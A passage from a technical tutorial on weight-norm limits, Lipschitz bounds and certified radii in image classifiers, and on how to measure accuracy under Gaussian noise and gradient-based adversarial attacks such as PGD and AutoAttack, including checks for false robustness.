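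A deep network has no simple formula for the distance to its boundary, but the layer norms provide a guaranteed minimum. Suppose two inputs to a layer differ by a vector of length t. After multiplication by the weight matrix W, the outputs differ by at most σ(W) × t, where σ(W) is the spectral norm. The bias cancels out. ReLU cannot increase the difference, since replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Repeating the argument for each layer gives the product bound

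L ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_n)

for a network with n layers. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give similar rules for other ways to combine layers. If a network adds the outputs of two branches, as residual networks do, their Lipschitz bounds add up as well.

To turn L into a guarantee, consider how much a disturbance of length ε can lower the margin. It can lower the correct logit by some amount a and raise a competing logit by some amount b. The whole list of logits moves by at most Lε, so a² + b² is at most (Lε)². Under that condition, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and the largest value is √2 × Lε. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

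ε < margin / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Three layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, give L = 8, so an image with a margin of 1 has a certified radius of 1/(1.414 × 8) = 0.088. On MNIST, a perturbation of that size spread evenly over all 784 pixels changes each by only 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels.

The radius depends on the ratio of margin to L, so scaling down the weights does not increase it. Without biases, halving the weights in all three layers reduces L from 8 to 1 and the margin from 1 to 1/8, so the radius stays at 0.088. Networks with biases behave the same way if the biases shrink to match. Any ReLU network without normalisation can therefore meet any positive limit on its layer norms without changing its predictions. The limit rules out no decision boundary unless the method also stops the weights from shrinking,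 as orthogonalisation does.

Rescaling the weights does change the loss. As Galloway and colleagues point out, multiplying every weight in an l-layer network by c multiplies the logits by c^l. When the logits are small, the network assigns similar probabilities to all classes, so correctly classified images still contribute to the loss, as in the linear case. The rescaled network has the same adversarial examples as the original, although the smaller or larger logits can cause some attacks to miss them.

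The product bound may also be far above the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100. But together the layers multiply each feature by 1, so the true constant is 1. The bound equals the true constant only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. In this example, the second layer shrinks that direction most.

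Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this gap in a small convolutional network with ordinary training. Their bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median adversarial perturbation they found was 0.97, about 80 times as large. The gap was much smaller in networks trained specifically to increase the certified radius.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is impractical. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently for all networks. They also describe an optimisation method that gives tighter upper bounds than the product of layer norms but requires more computation.

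### Large norms in robust networks

A small L and a large margin together guarantee robustness, but large norms don't necessarily make a network fragile, as people often assume. Liang and Huang prove that a network with large layer norms can have a small global Lipschitz constant, and that even when this constant is large, the output may not change sharply near real images.

Their first proposition is that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and a Lipschitz constant of 0. In the proof, one layer passes on only some features and the next layer uses only the others. For instance, the first might multiply feature 1 by a million and feature 2 by zero, and the second might do the reverse. The output is then zero for every image, which makes the network useless as a classifier, but the example shows that large norms do not imply a large Lipschitz constant.

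Their second proposition shows that if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a network can classify every image correctly under every attack of size ε and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. In the proof, the steep part of the function lies where there are no images. For example, if all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the network's output can jump between two nearby points whose pixel values are around 3. This makes the global constant huge but has no effect on real images or on altered versions of them.

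The separation assumption is reasonable for small ε, because otherwise one altered image could belong to two classes. The proof relies on the theorem that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function, so it shows that such networks exist but gives no reason to expect training to find one. Norms may therefore still matter in practice, but the proposition does show that a large global constant is not proof of fragility and that the local constant near the images is more informative.

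Liang and Huang also argue that a small global Lipschitz constant can reduce accuracy because it limits what the network can express. Their example is the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1. Its slope reaches −4 at x = 0.5, so no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit it well. The objection is sound when the output values themselves matter, but a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, which it can do with scaled-down logits. If a tight limit lowers a classifier's accuracy, the likely reason is how the limit interacts with the usual loss, which stays high when logits are small.

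### Rescaling between ReLU layers

In ReLU networks, the norms of individual layers are partly arbitrary, because doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged. A single hidden unit can be rescaled in the same way. *Path-SGD* (2015) defines this rescaling as multiplying all the weights into a unit by a positive number c and dividing all the weights out of it by c. For example, if a unit has incoming weights (3, 4) and one outgoing weight of 0.2, the sum of their squares is 25.04. Dividing the incoming weights by 5 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 5 reduces the sum to 2 without changing the function the network computes.

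Rescaling single units can change the product bound too. In the two-layer example with factors of 10 and 0.1, rescaling both hidden units turns both matrices into identity matrices, so the bound falls from 100 to 1 while the function stays the same. Two trained networks may therefore differ in their layer norms only because they divide their scale differently between layers.

Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that weight decay is ineffective in deep networks because scale can move between layers. They find that the smallest penalty an N-layer network can reach by moving scale between whole layers is N times the Nth root of the product of the squared layer norms. The network reaches this minimum when all the layers have equal norms. Doubling one layer's norm multiplies that layer's penalty by 4, but in a ten-layer network it raises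 the smallest total penalty by only 15%, because moving scale to the other layers offsets most of the increase.

Calling the penalty "ineffective" is too strong, because it still rises with the product of the norms and the experimenter can strengthen it. The argument does not apply in the same way to a hard limit on every layer, which caps the product however the network distributes its scale, but it does apply if one layer has no limit.

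Rescaling leaves the current function unchanged but affects what the network learns next. For a unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, the gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to u. If both weights are 1, a gradient step changes them by the same proportion. If u is 10 and v is 0.1, the proportional change in v is 10,000 times that in u. *Path-SGD* gives an example of two networks that compute the same function before an update and very different functions after it. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in networks without normalisation layers, rescaling a unit alters the relative speeds at which its incoming and outgoing weights change direction. A norm limit applied during training can therefore alter the result by changing how fast different layers learn, even if it does not make the function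 smoother.

### Batch normalisation

With batch normalisation, one layer's weights can shrink without any compensating change in other layers. The normalisation step subtracts each feature's batch average and divides by its standard deviation. Halving the preceding weights halves each feature along with its average and standard deviation, so the normalised output is the same. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows that penalising these weights does not make the network's function any simpler.

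The penalty does change the effective learning rate. Only the direction of the weights matters here, and a gradient step changes that direction more when the weights are small. For plain gradient descent, van Laarhoven derives an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal learning rate, so halving the weights has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. In his experiments on CIFAR-10, settings with the same effective learning rate had roughly the same test error. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every step, changing the strength of the penalty made almost no difference unless the penalty was very large.

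Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018). Weight decay raised the test accuracy of a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) from 73.6% to 77.7%. They then trained the same kind of network without decay, but after each epoch rescaled every normalised layer to match its norm at the same epoch of the run with decay. This rescaling does not immediately change the network's predictions, but it produced almost all of the improvement. Adding weight decay to the last layer, which had no normalisation, produced the rest.

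If a bounded and an unbounded network both use batch normalisation, the bounded one may do better on clean and noisy images just because its effective learning rate stayed higher. An experimenter cannot rule this out without tuning the learning rate separately for the unbounded network.

Very small weights before a normalisation step can make training unstable. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) prove in *Weight-norm Criticality* that halving these weights quadruples the curvature of the loss with respect to them. In their experiments, strong weight decay caused sudden jumps in the training loss of networks with normalisation, but not of similar MNIST networks without it.

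Batch normalisation also affects the Lipschitz bound. After training, it multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation. Suppose a layer has a spectral norm of 1, all its features have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learned scales are 1. The normalisation then multiplies every feature by 10, so the two steps together have a norm of 10. Tsuzuku and colleagues account for this by computing the norm of the layer and its normalisation as one operation. The same calculation shows whether a norm limit has restricted the trained function at all.

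### What general theorems prove

Two kinds of theorem relate weight norms to robustness without reference to a particular trained network. One kind extends Bartlett's 1996 result on small weights and generalisation. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, bound the robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between the average loss under attack on new images and on the training images. For a fully connected network with l layers, the main term of their bound is proportional to

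(B + ε) × h × √(l log l) × M₁ × … × M_l / √n.

Here B is the largest length of any training image, h is the largest layer width (including the input), M_i is the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer i, and n is the number of training images. The theorem assumes that the training and test images are independent samples from the same source, that the loss has a maximum value, and that the weights stay within these limits.

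Smaller limits reduce this bound, but it covers only the gap between training and test loss. A network with very small weights may have a gap close to zero because its loss is equally high on training and test images. The bound is also too large to give a useful number. For MNIST with B = 28, ε = 2, three layers with Frobenius norms of 10, and a largest width of 784, the formula gives about 170,000, leaving out constant factors, but the gap cannot exceed 1 if the loss lies between 0 and 1.

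The theorem is more useful as a reason to look for a trend. Xiao and colleagues found in their experiments that networks with larger weight norms tended to have larger robust generalisation gaps. This correlation does not show that limiting the norms would close the gap.

The other kind of theorem seems to contradict the case for small weights. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, consider networks with one hidden layer of k units. The vector of outgoing weights has length at most A, and each unit's vector of incoming weights has length at most B. They prove that if such a network nearly fits n randomly labelled points, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least

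(c / AB) × √(n/k),

where c is about 0.007. Tighter weight limits make A and B smaller, so they raise the minimum Lipschitz constant.

The product bound helps to explain this, since it implies that the same network has a Lipschitz constant of at most AB√k. As the limits tighten, this maximum falls while the minimum in the theorem rises. Once the maximum is below the minimum, no network within the limits can fit the data. So the theorem implies that networks with tight limits can fit random labels only by using most of the variation that the limits allow, if they can fit them at all. It does not imply that shrinking a given network's weights makes it less smooth.

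The assumptions are far from the conditions of an image experiment. The points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1 and their labels are unrelated to their positions, whereas similar images of digits usually show the same digit. The minimum Lipschitz constant is also weak. With 60,000 points, 256 hidden units and AB = 1, it is only 0.11, but any function that equals 1 at one point of the sphere and −1 at another needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because the two points are at most 2 apart.

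Husain and Balle interpret their result as evidence that smooth fitting requires large networks, with about as many hidden units as data points if there is one hidden layer and the weights are bounded. This condition is necessary for fitting random labels smoothly, but it does not guarantee that a larger network will be smooth or predict whether a norm limit will help or harm a classifier trained on MNIST.

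## How to measure accuracy under noise and attack

Theory does not settle whether a norm limit makes a trained classifier more robust, so the experimenter has to measure it. The measurement needs care because details such as the scale of a network's logits can change the result by more than the norm limit does.

### Accuracy under noise

The noise strength σ should refer to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and the program should add the noise before it normalises the input. Many programs normalise by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. If the program adds noise with σ = 0.3 after that step, the noise strength on the original scale is only 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.09. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* correctly adds noise, clips, and then normalises. The attack limit ε shrinks in the same way if the program applies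 the attack after normalisation. Making normalisation the first layer of the network avoids both mistakes, because noise and attacks then act on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

The experimenter should also state whether the program clips the noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so clipping removes the noise from about half of them. At σ = 0.3, it reduces the typical ℓ2 norm of the noise from 8.4 to about 5.9 and brightens the black background by 0.12 on average. Both versions are reasonable tests, but their results are not comparable.

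Every network should be tested on the same noisy images, so that an unlucky draw of noise affects all the networks. The experimenter can generate these images once and store them. Averaging accuracy over several draws reduces the remaining variation. With 10,000 test images and 80% accuracy, the standard deviation between draws is at most 0.4 percentage points, and averaging ten draws reduces it to at most 0.13. Measuring how much accuracy varies between training runs requires training more networks, not just drawing more noise.

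Networks need to be tested at several values of σ, because every network scores close to its clean accuracy when σ is very small and performs at chance when σ is very large. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, tested 30 evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.5. They counted how often noise left a network's prediction unchanged, whether or not the prediction was right. By that measure, as they point out, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, so they compared only networks with similar clean accuracy. Noisy accuracy avoids this problem because it counts correct predictions, but it is still best plotted as a curve that starts at σ = 0, so that readers can see the clean accuracy too.

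The comparison should include a network trained on noisy images without a norm limit. Training on noise is the most direct way to improve accuracy on noisy images, so this network shows how much of the achievable gain the norm limit provides. If the plain network scores 80%, the bounded one 86% and the noise-trained one 95%, the limit helps but is a poor substitute for noisy training images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple recipe, which adds noise of strength σ to each training image, with σ picked at random between 0 and a chosen maximum.

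Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues warn in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* (2024) that noise training often lowers clean accuracy, so the experimenter should report both clean and noisy accuracy for this baseline. Noise training also doesn't eliminate errors under noise. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15, it correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

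A noise-trained network has already seen the test disturbance in training and the others have not, so it is also worth testing disturbances that are new to all of them. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard sets. One for CIFAR images has 19 corruptions, including blur, fog and reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity. Another has ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from those 19. Nguyen and colleagues also covered parts of the image and lowered its resolution, and both changes are easy to make to MNIST images.

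Training that improves accuracy on one corruption may reduce it on another. In tests by Ford and colleagues, training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 59.3% to 91.8% on shot noise, which imitates random variation in the light reaching a camera sensor, but lowered it from 92.2% to 58.9% on reduced-contrast images. File format can also affect measured accuracy. One of their ImageNet networks scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise when the program added the noise in memory, but 10% on the published JPEG files of the same corruption.

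Wang and colleagues describe a summary measure for such tests, the relative corruption error, which divides the increase in a network's error by the increase in the baseline's. In the invented MNIST example, the bounded network lost 12.4 points under noise and the plain one lost 18.0, so the ratio is 0.69. A ratio below 1 means the bounded network loses less accuracy than the plain one.

### The link between noisy and adversarial accuracy

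Ford and colleagues argue that errors under noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness. For a linear classifier, the error rate under noise determines the distance to the boundary. If noise of strength σ causes an error with probability μ, the nearest error is at distance

d = σ × z(μ),

where z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. For a 1% error rate, z is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23.

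They then tested whether neural networks follow the same rule. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. On average, noise training and adversarial training each increased both this σ and the distance to the nearest error found, though noise training had more effect on σ and adversarial training on the distance.

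For any classifier, errors under Gaussian noise limit how far noisy images can be from an error. If a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies are misclassified, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within σ × z(μ) of an error. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. This theorem doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, which is the distance that robust accuracy depends on.

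Accuracy under noise can help check whether a gain in robust accuracy is real. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had appeared to work only because they disrupted the attacker's gradients, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a norm limit raises robust accuracy a lot but leaves accuracy under noise unchanged, the experimenter should suspect that the attack is failing to find adversarial examples.

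But this would not be proof, particularly on MNIST. An adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations scored only 78.2% under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to threshold its pixels. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* reports another mismatch on KMNIST, where weight decay gave large distances to the decision boundary along random directions but poor protection against attack.

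Noise training can also fail to protect a network against adversarial attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, an ordinary MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Two similar networks trained with random pixel changes misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

### The threat model and the choice of ε

A threat model defines what the attacker knows and may change. For a norm comparison, the attacker should know everything about the network, including its weights, and any wrong answer should count as a success. The altered image must keep its pixel values between 0 and 1 and stay within ε of the original in a stated norm. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) also treats full access to the network as the most demanding test.

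The usual limits on attack size for CIFAR-10, which Yan and colleagues also use, are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes). Robustness in one norm may not carry over to another. One of their networks, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, kept 45.8% accuracy under those attacks but only 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks. A comparison of spectral limits should include ℓ2 attacks, which match the spectral norm, as well as the more common ℓ∞ attacks.

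The test is trivial if ε is too small. A limit of 1/255 lets an attacker change each pixel by only one grey level, so robust accuracy will usually be close to clean accuracy. No network can score well if ε is too large. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that image one label, which is correct for only one digit, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 11.35%, the share of the test set made up of 1s, the most common digit.

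Between these extremes, the right range depends on the training method. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* justifies ε = 0.25 for MNIST because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits. But networks trained without adversarial examples fail almost completely at that limit. If a bounded and a plain network both score 0%, the test can't show whether one of them was more robust at ε = 0.05. These networks need an accuracy curve over several smaller values, perhaps from 0.02 to 0.15, while adversarially trained MNIST networks can be compared at 0.3.

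Accuracy should be plotted against the perturbation limit ε, not the number of attack steps. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* fixed ε at 32/255 and varied the number of steps, each of size 2/255. An attack that starts from the original image needs 16 steps to reach the limit, so a curve over steps mixes the size of the perturbation with how thoroughly the attack searches.

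### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method takes one step. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient).

Finally, it clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. Ignoring clipping, this is the strongest ℓ∞ attack on a two-class linear classifier. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a single large step may miss adversarial examples that several smaller steps would find.

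Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes those smaller steps. For an ℓ∞ attack, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move each pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value.
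4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

For example, if a pixel starts at 0.95 and ε is 0.1, it may take any value from 0.85 to 1. If it has reached 0.99 and the next step adds 0.025, the program sets it to 1. For an ℓ2 attack, the program moves the image a fixed distance along the gradient, then shortens the total perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

Since PGD may get stuck, the experimenter should run it from several random starts and count an image as robust only if every attack fails. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with five starts of 40 steps each, in which an image counts as an error if any of the 200 steps produces a wrong answer.

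The same rule applies when the experimenter uses several attacks. Suppose a network classifies 100 clean images correctly, one attack fools it on images 1 to 20, and another fools it on images 11 to 30. Accuracy is 80% under each attack alone, but together the attacks fool the network on 30 images, so robust accuracy is at most 70%.

### Large logits and vanishing gradients

PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers also minimise in training. This creates a problem specific to comparisons of weight norms. With two classes, if the correct logit exceeds the other by g, the gradient of the loss is −1/(1 + e^g) times the gradient of g.

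If g is 110, that factor is about 1.7 × 10^−48. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, and zero has no sign, so the pixels don't change. Dividing both logits by 10 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it reduces the gap to 11 and makes the factor 1.7 × 10^−5, which the computer can represent.

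Rounding also weakens attacks at much smaller gaps. Above a gap of about 17, the computed probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, so the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit becomes zero. Only the part that raises the other logits remains.

Unconstrained training tends to produce larger logits, since a classifier that gets its training images right can lower its loss by scaling up its logits. A plain network may therefore survive a simple PGD attack for numerical reasons, while the same attack works at full strength on a bounded network with smaller logits. The comparison would then overstate the plain network's relative robustness and may hide a real benefit of the norm limit.

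*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found this failure in defensive distillation, a training method that divides the logits by a temperature T before computing probabilities. Training this way makes the logits about T times larger. Attacks that used the undivided logits after training usually got gradients of zero, and dividing by T again made the attacks work. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that a defender can disrupt an attacker's search just by changing the temperature after training.

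*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that training at high temperatures makes classifiers far more robust to gradient attacks. This result needs a test with rescaled logits before it can count as real robustness.

Very small logits can cause the opposite error. When ten logits are almost equal, the cross-entropy gradient pushes towards all nine wrong classes at once rather than mainly towards the easiest one. A simple attack may therefore overstate a tightly bounded network's robustness. Hitaj and colleagues tested the effect of scaling up logits on a network whose adversarial training gave more weight to images near the decision boundary. Multiplying the logits by 10 during the attack strengthened it, reducing the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 43.9%. With ordinary adversarial training, the same change weakened the attack, and measured accuracy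 rose from 46.7% to 52.6%.

No single scale works for every network, so the experimenter should try several and count an image as robust only if the attack fails at every one. Hitaj and colleagues tried factors from 0.01 to 100.

Another remedy is a loss that does not depend on the logit scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, propose the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

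DLR = −(correct logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the correct logit is 7.1 and the next two are 5.9 and 4.1, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(7.1 − 5.9)/(7.1 − 4.1) = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. A positive loss means the network has misclassified the image. Across 43 networks built to resist ℓ∞ attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.0% when the attack used cross-entropy and 48.5% when it used DLR.

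Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits for each image. An earlier version divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, so a gap of 110 becomes 1. Yu and colleagues instead derive a scale that minimises the worst-case rounding error. They report that this scale gives stronger attacks than unscaled cross-entropy, DLR or the earlier version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

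A test can show whether an attack depends on the logit scale. The experimenter copies the bounded network, multiplies the last layer's weights and biases in the copy by 100, and attacks both networks from the same starting points. The two networks classify every input identically, so their true robust accuracy is the same. If the measured values differ substantially, the attack isn't suitable for comparing networks with different norms.

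### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the result depends less on the experimenter's skill. Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and carries over part of the previous move. It checks progress at set points, such as steps 22, 41 and 57 of a 100-step run. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better points, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

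The full procedure is:

1. Run Auto-PGD for 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Run Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aiming in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. For MNIST, these are all the wrong digits.
3. Run FAB, which repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it, again with nine target classes.
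4. Run Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.
5. Count an image as robust only if the network classifies the original correctly and all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. For 48 of them, it measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. Four examples show why one attack isn't enough.

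| Defence and data set | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Kernel-based mapping, MNIST | 98.9% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| Level-set training, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
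| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The level-set network has the logit problem. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel, so the attack that uses this gradient barely changed accuracy, while the other three attacks cut it roughly in half. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes. Its gradients are therefore unreliable for finding attacks, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy the most. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST networks, though it tied with another attack on one.

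Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the *RobustBench* ranking lists the best known accuracy for each defence alongside its AutoAttack result.

AutoAttack remains a common standard, but Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets can make attack results misleading. They built AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions. A norm comparison therefore needs the same tested code and the same number of steps, starts and queries for both networks.

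### Checks for false robustness

Even a standard attack can fail on an unusual network, so the experimenter should look for signs that the measured robust accuracy is too high. If it keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or more random starts, the original attack was too weak. Stable accuracy is not enough to show robustness, however. Hitaj and colleagues note that 200 very fine PGD steps barely changed the defence's accuracy, even though rescaling the logits exposed its weakness.

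Plotting robust accuracy against ε also helps check the attack. True robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows, because a larger limit permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. It should also fall to zero, or near zero, when ε is very large. An attack is broken if the network still classifies 60% of MNIST images correctly at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, where every image can become the same grey.

Transferred attacks can reveal when a direct attack fails because of the network's own gradients. The experimenter computes adversarial images on one network, the surrogate, and tests them on another. If they cause more errors than a direct attack on the tested network, the direct attack missed some adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a mild case, in which a one-step attack computed directly on an adversarially trained network caused a 17.9% error rate, while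 images transferred from an ordinary network caused 19.6%.

Failure to transfer is much weaker evidence, because the result depends heavily on ε and the surrogate. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), PGD images from one robust surrogate fooled non-robust networks 78.5% of the time on average at 16/255. But every attack transferred poorly in both directions between two networks with the same architecture when only one was optimised for robustness. The paper limits perturbations to 4/255 in its main tests, because large perturbations can cause errors just by degrading the image. A comparison of norm limits should therefore use several surrogates, including a separately trained network with the same norm limit as the target.

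Gradient-free attacks are useful for the same reason, but they also need enough computation. Croce and Hein measured 20.4% accuracy for the k-winners-take-all network under Square Attack with 5,000 queries. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. If Square Attack finds many errors that the gradient attacks missed, the experimenter should strengthen the attacks and rerun them on both the bounded and the plain network.

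## How to tell robustness from reduced overfitting

In the invented MNIST example, the bounded network gets 86% of the noisy test images right and the plain one gets 80%. These figures do not show why the bounded network does better. It may react less to noise, or it may only have overfitted less, in which case another way of reducing overfitting might work just as well.

### Two meanings of overfitting

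Overfitting usually means a large generalisation gap, but it can also mean that the decision boundary passes too close to the training images, which is how Galloway and colleagues use the word. They argue that a network trained without weight decay fits accidental features tightly, which leaves its boundary near the data. They attribute most adversarial examples found in practice to this kind of overfitting. They also think researchers had dismissed weight decay as a defence partly because those researchers did not see adversarial examples as an overfitting problem.

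A classifier can be easy to attack without overfitting, and vice versa. Suppose a network classifies 98% of both training and test images correctly, but its decision boundary is only 0.1 away from every image in ℓ2 distance. Its generalisation gap is zero, yet an attack only slightly larger than 0.1 can change every prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, classifies every training image correctly. Its boundary runs halfway between the closest training images of different classes, so no boundary that separates those two images could have a larger minimum distance to them. But if some training labels are wrong, the classifier will give those wrong labels to many test images and have a large generalisation gap.

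A norm limit may affect both robustness and overfitting. If it moves the decision boundary away from the images, then "less overfitted" in the geometric sense and "more robust" describe the same change. An experimenter can test only the narrower explanation that the limit improved accuracy on noisy images by reducing the generalisation gap.

### Splitting the gain into two parts

Noisy test accuracy equals noisy training accuracy minus the noisy generalisation gap. For any two networks, therefore,

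gain in noisy test accuracy = gain in noisy training accuracy + reduction in the noisy generalisation gap.

To measure noisy training accuracy, the experimenter adds fresh noise to the training images after training and tests the classifier on them with dropout and augmentation switched off. The accuracy printed during training is unsuitable because the weights change during each epoch.

The 6-point gain in the MNIST example could arise in very different ways.

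| | Noisy training accuracy, plain | Noisy training accuracy, bounded | Noisy gap, plain | Noisy gap, bounded | Gain on training images | Gain from smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 81.5% | 87% | 1.5 points | 1 point | 5.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Case B | 87% | 87% | 7 points | 1 point | 0 points | 6 points |

In case A, 5.5 points of the bounded network's 6-point advantage appear on the training images, so a smaller gap between training and test accuracy explains only half a point. A decision boundary further from the images would produce this result, but so would a plain network that had trained badly and misclassified many training images even without noise, so the experimenter also needs accuracy on the clean training images. If that is 99.9% for the plain network and 99.5% for the bounded one, noise lowers their training accuracy by 18.4 and 12.5 points respectively,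 and the bounded network is less sensitive to noise on those images. Case A still does not show that the norm limit is the only way to get this benefit.

In case B, the bounded network handles noise no better on its training images, so the whole gain comes from the smaller gap. Reduced overfitting is the natural explanation, and dropout might have had the same effect, but the limit may also have made the network less sensitive around new images. The plain network could have pushed its boundary away from the images it memorised while leaving it close to others. With the clean training accuracies above, the limit reduces the clean gap by only 0.8 points, from 1.9 to 1.1, but the noisy gap by 6. Overfitting as measured on clean images therefore cannot explain most of the gain.

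Noisy gaps can be even larger than in case B. For the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network of Ford and colleagues, the gap was 22.4 points.

The same identity holds for attacks if the experimenter runs the same attack on training and test images. A random sample of the training images is enough if attacking all of them takes too long. In adversarial training, the gap under attack can grow late in the run, an effect known as robust overfitting.

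### Why the gap should be in accuracy, not loss

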